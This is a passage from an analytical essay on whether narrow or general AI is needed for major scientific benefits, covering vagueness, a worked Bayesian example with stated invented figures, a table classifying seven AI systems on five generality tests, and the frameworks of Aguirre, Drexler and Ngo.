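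Most philosophers who study vagueness think this reasoning contains a mistake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), but they disagree about where. Epistemicists believe one particular grain does make the difference, although nobody can know which. Supervaluationists count a sentence as true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the vague word precise, and as neither true nor false if it is true on only some. Both groups agree that a million grains make a heap, and both could agree that AlphaFold 2 is narrow.

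The paradox gives regulators another reason to fix a line. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on dieters who don't care about the difference one chocolate will make to their weight. Similarly, a regulator who approved every system only slightly more general than the last would eventually approve anything.

However, vagueness explains only part of the trouble with "narrow" and "general". A sorites argument needs a single scale, such as the number of grains in a heap, but people judge generality on several. India is bigger than Canada by population but smaller by area, and agreeing on how big a country must be to count as "big" would not settle which is bigger. In many disagreements about AlphaEvolve, people may likewise agree on every fact about the system but classify it differently because they use different tests.

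### When an unclear word damages an argument

An unclear boundary weakens an argument if its evidence comes only from borderline cases. If AlphaEvolve were the only example for the sufficiency argument, the premise would be true on some tests of narrowness and false on others. But the argument's usual example is AlphaFold 2, which is clearly narrow. The extrapolation argument has clear cases too, since Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are general models and each resolved more than a quarter of the 492 sequence conjectures.

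A more serious problem arises when the word "general" describes a different property from the one that produces the benefit or the danger. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out transactions worth millions of dollars. The two could be equally narrow, but the second can do far more damage. They therefore rate "efficacy", a system's power to affect its surroundings, separately from generality. They note that the same base model can receive very different ratings depending on the tools and environment its developers give it.

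The same problem affects benefits. AlphaFold 2 had advantages that another narrow system might lack, such as its archive of solved structures. It can therefore be narrow even if that isn't why it succeeded, just as a general model may succeed in mathematics because of its skill and not its breadth.

An argument can also fail because a word changes meaning between the premises and the conclusion. Suppose someone calls AlphaEvolve narrow because users can only ask it to improve code, and concludes that its benefits did not need general AI. The premise is about the product users see, but the conclusion is about whether anybody had to build a model like Gemini. Supporters of general AI would make the same mistake if they called Evo 2 general because it covers all domains of life, and then treated its success as evidence about AI that can do almost any mental work.

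### How much evidence does a doubtful classification lose?

A small calculation shows how uncertainty about a classification weakens the evidence. All the numbers in it are invented. It compares two hypotheses, that narrow AI is enough for the great benefits and that general AI is necessary. Under each hypothesis, a great scientific success has these probabilities of coming from each source:

| Source of the success | If narrow AI is enough | If general AI is necessary |
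|---|---|---|
| A narrow part | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| A general part | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Nobody can tell | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies the earlier odds by a ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if narrow AI is enough})}{P(\text{evidence if general AI is necessary})}$$

If a success certainly came from a narrow part, the ratio is 0.6/0.2, so the evidence favours the first hypothesis by 3 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would now give that hypothesis a 75 per cent probability. If nobody can classify the success, the ratio is 0.2/0.2, or 1, and the odds stay the same.

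Now suppose that someone reports a success as narrow, using a method of classification that is right 80 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent of the time, it mistakes narrow for general or general for narrow. It makes no report on the successes that nobody can classify. The ratio is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.52}{0.28} \approx 1.9$$

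The report still favours the first hypothesis, but only by about 1.9 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would now give that hypothesis a 65 per cent probability.

Citing more successes may add less evidence than one would expect. If three reports of narrow successes had independent errors, together they would favour the first hypothesis by about 6.4 to 1. If the same rule produced all three reports, and was either right about all of them or wrong about all of them, the ratio would fall to about 3.5 to 1. The second case is closer to that of AlphaProof, AlphaProof Nexus and AlphaEvolve, because their classification depends partly on the same decision about how to count Gemini's contribution.

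The result for unclassifiable successes depends on the equal figures in the last row of the table. If general AI were necessary, developers might build more hybrids, so the probabilities in the last column might be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. An unclassifiable success would then favour general AI by 0.3 to 0.2, or 1.5 to 1. Defenders of narrow AI can reply that developers also use general models for convenience, but they can't dismiss hybrids just because nobody knows how to classify them.

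### Seven systems under the five tests

Each label is a rough judgement of how a system as a whole compares with AI systems of every kind, not just others in its field.

| System | Breadth | Learning efficiency | All computable environments | User requests | Human adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| AlphaProof | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Fairly general within mathematics |
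| AlphaProof Nexus | Narrow | Fairly general | Probably narrow | Narrow | Fairly general within mathematics |
| AlphaEvolve | Mixed | Fairly general | Unclear | Narrow | Narrow |
| Evo 2 | Narrow, but broad within genetics | Mixed | Probably narrow | Narrow | Mixed |
| STATE | Narrow | Narrow, with some transfer | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| C2S-Scale | Mixed | Mixed | Unclear | Mixed | Mixed |

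AlphaFold 2 is narrow on every test, so people can cite it as a narrow system without first agreeing on a definition. STATE is nearly as clearly narrow, but so far its benefits have been much smaller.

The sharpest disagreements are about Nexus and AlphaEvolve. Someone who judges them by user requests will call them narrow and may count their results in favour of the sufficiency argument. Judging them by learning efficiency gives a reason to count the same results for the other side, though this is open to dispute because Gemini's pretraining was vast.

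AlphaEvolve needs more human adjustment than Nexus only because it needs a new verifier each time, while Nexus can reuse Lean. The difference is therefore weak evidence of how general the language model is.

Evo 2's labels are mixed, in this case because they depend on how much weight one gives to breadth within a single field. C2S-Scale's labels are the least certain in the table because researchers have mostly tested it on the kinds of tasks it was trained on.

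Six of the seven systems are narrow when classified by user requests, but only AlphaFold 2, AlphaProof and STATE are narrow when classified by learning efficiency. An advocate for either side who chose the test after seeing the results could make the same successes look much more favourable to that side. Choosing the test first would prevent this, but people would still disagree about which test to choose. Several writers have proposed replacing the split between narrow and general with something more informative.

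### Autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate dimensions

The executive summary of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). The book's chapter on tools gives examples of systems with only one of them. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is intelligent. Aguirre considers these the least worrying kinds of system. Systems with two of the properties have more uses but are riskier, and he wants to keep full AGI, which has all three, out of reach.

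Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings support treating the dimensions separately. They rate AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at the same level of autonomy, A.3 on a scale that ends at A.5. Both can do most of their work independently but rely on people for some important decisions. But they rate AlphaGo at the lowest level of generality for a working system, and Claude two levels higher.

This replacement rescues the weaker form of the sufficiency argument, which claims only that the great benefits do not need all three properties at once. AlphaEvolve's use of Gemini is no longer a counterexample, provided that Gemini is not highly autonomous. The boundary of narrow AI also matters much less.

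The hard case is a system made of many parts. Aguirre would allow a combined system to be both highly general and highly capable if no single part came close to full AGI and people could strictly control the whole. His standard of control requires people to make the important decisions and developers to guarantee limits on what the system can do when it acts by itself. By a guarantee he means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes mathematical proofs about software can provide some of these guarantees, but says people can currently produce such proofs only for quite short programs and simple properties.

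AlphaEvolve can run for thousands of rounds without human help, so its developers would need to provide this kind of guarantee. They would also have to show that the Gemini models inside it were not close to full AGI. As Gemini improved, AlphaEvolve could become forbidden even if its tasks stayed the same.

The boundary of autonomy is also unclear. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that researchers have no standard definition of an agent, and they treat autonomy as one of five dimensions on which agents differ. OpenAI's definition emphasises accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasises language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. AlphaEvolve seems to meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, because a fixed loop controls when it calls Gemini and what it does with Gemini's edits. Aguirre's scheme therefore has three unclear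 boundaries instead of one, but it is still an improvement because it lets people say which property worries them.

### Broad capability from many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed "comprehensive AI services" as a way to get broad capability without a single general agent. Many systems would each perform a bounded task for people or for other systems. Some would coordinate the rest, and others would develop new services when people wanted them.

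His main example is translation. A translator takes in a text, returns another, and is then finished. Deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering could improve the translation, but a well-designed system would use that knowledge only to translate. A system can therefore know about almost everything and still do one bounded task. AlphaEvolve can be seen the same way, since Gemini may draw on anything it has learned but can only propose edits to a program.

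Drexler also separates the ability to learn from competence. A general learning method makes it possible to acquire a skill but doesn't supply it. Developers can use a powerful learning method to build a product that does no learning itself. He sees little reason to put the machinery for developing AI inside a system that only designs aircraft or translates. On this view, even very general methods of AI development could produce mostly narrow products.

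Which argument this helps depends on what "general AI" means. Drexler (2019) wrote in his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, that the "C" in CAIS serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI. He also described automated service development as general intelligence. In a 2018 talk published by Effective Altruism, he explained that he avoided the term AGI because people use it to mean an agent.

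Drexler's model therefore supports the claim that great benefits do not require a general *agent*, but not the claim that they do not require general AI, because the services together would amount to general AI. Someone who accepts the extrapolation argument could even welcome the model and predict that the benefits will grow as the collection of services becomes more complete.

The hard case is the part that develops new services. AlphaEvolve does a little of this work when it writes a narrow program to schedule computing jobs, but people still choose the problem and write the verifier. Drexler's list of development tasks is much longer and includes interpreting people's requests, asking for clarification, suggesting designs, testing the resulting system and monitoring it in use. A single AI that did all of this for any request would be hard to call bounded.

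Drexler could answer that separate services would share the work under human guidance, and that developing one translation system is a task with a clear end. That may be right, but none of the seven systems tests whether such a collection of services could deal with scientific problems that nobody listed in advance. Drexler also wrote before companies began to sell one language model for translation, programming and thousands of other purposes. A modern collection of services might consist largely of the same general model given different instructions, which would reopen the question of whether somebody has to build that model.

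The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) after discussing the model with Drexler over several months. He found the model's ideas important but was sceptical of many of its conclusions.

### Training for a task and training to generalise

Ngo also contrasts two ways to give an AI system its abilities. In the task-based approach, developers train a system specifically for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, they train it on a broad range of material and rely on it to handle new tasks with little or no further training. AlphaFold 2 is a clear product of the task-based approach, while a language model that follows instructions for an unfamiliar task depends on the generalisation-based one.

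Ngo's distinction is most useful to the extrapolation argument because it identifies an ability the argument depends on. AI systems may have to apply what they learned elsewhere to problems that have neither solved examples nor automatic scoring. Evidence that they do this increasingly well would directly support the extrapolation argument, whatever people called the systems.

The distinction also suggests limiting the sufficiency argument to benefits for which developers can collect the right training data or build a good verifier. The argument would then cover protein structures, and perhaps drug responses if laboratories measured enough of them.

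Evo 2 remains hard to classify because it fits both descriptions, depending on how biologists use it. It generalises within one field when it scores BRCA1 mutations zero-shot, but the classifier that researchers built with it for the same gene is task-based.

Whether AlphaProof generalises depends on how we count tasks, which is an old problem. It looks task-based because it trained on 80 million practice statements, but every theorem it proves at a competition is new to it. Proving these theorems counts as generalising if each one is a separate task, but not if proving theorems is a single task that it trained for.

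The most important hard case may be the general language model itself. Companies now train these models heavily on mathematics and programming as well as on broad text. When Gemini proves a theorem in Lean, the ability may come from broad knowledge, direct practice or both, and outsiders rarely know how much practice there was. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model, one with all Lean code removed from its training data, and giving both the same manual and conjectures. If the copy without Lean practice did almost as well, that would be good evidence of generalisation. If it failed, much of the apparent benefit of a general model would come from training for the task.
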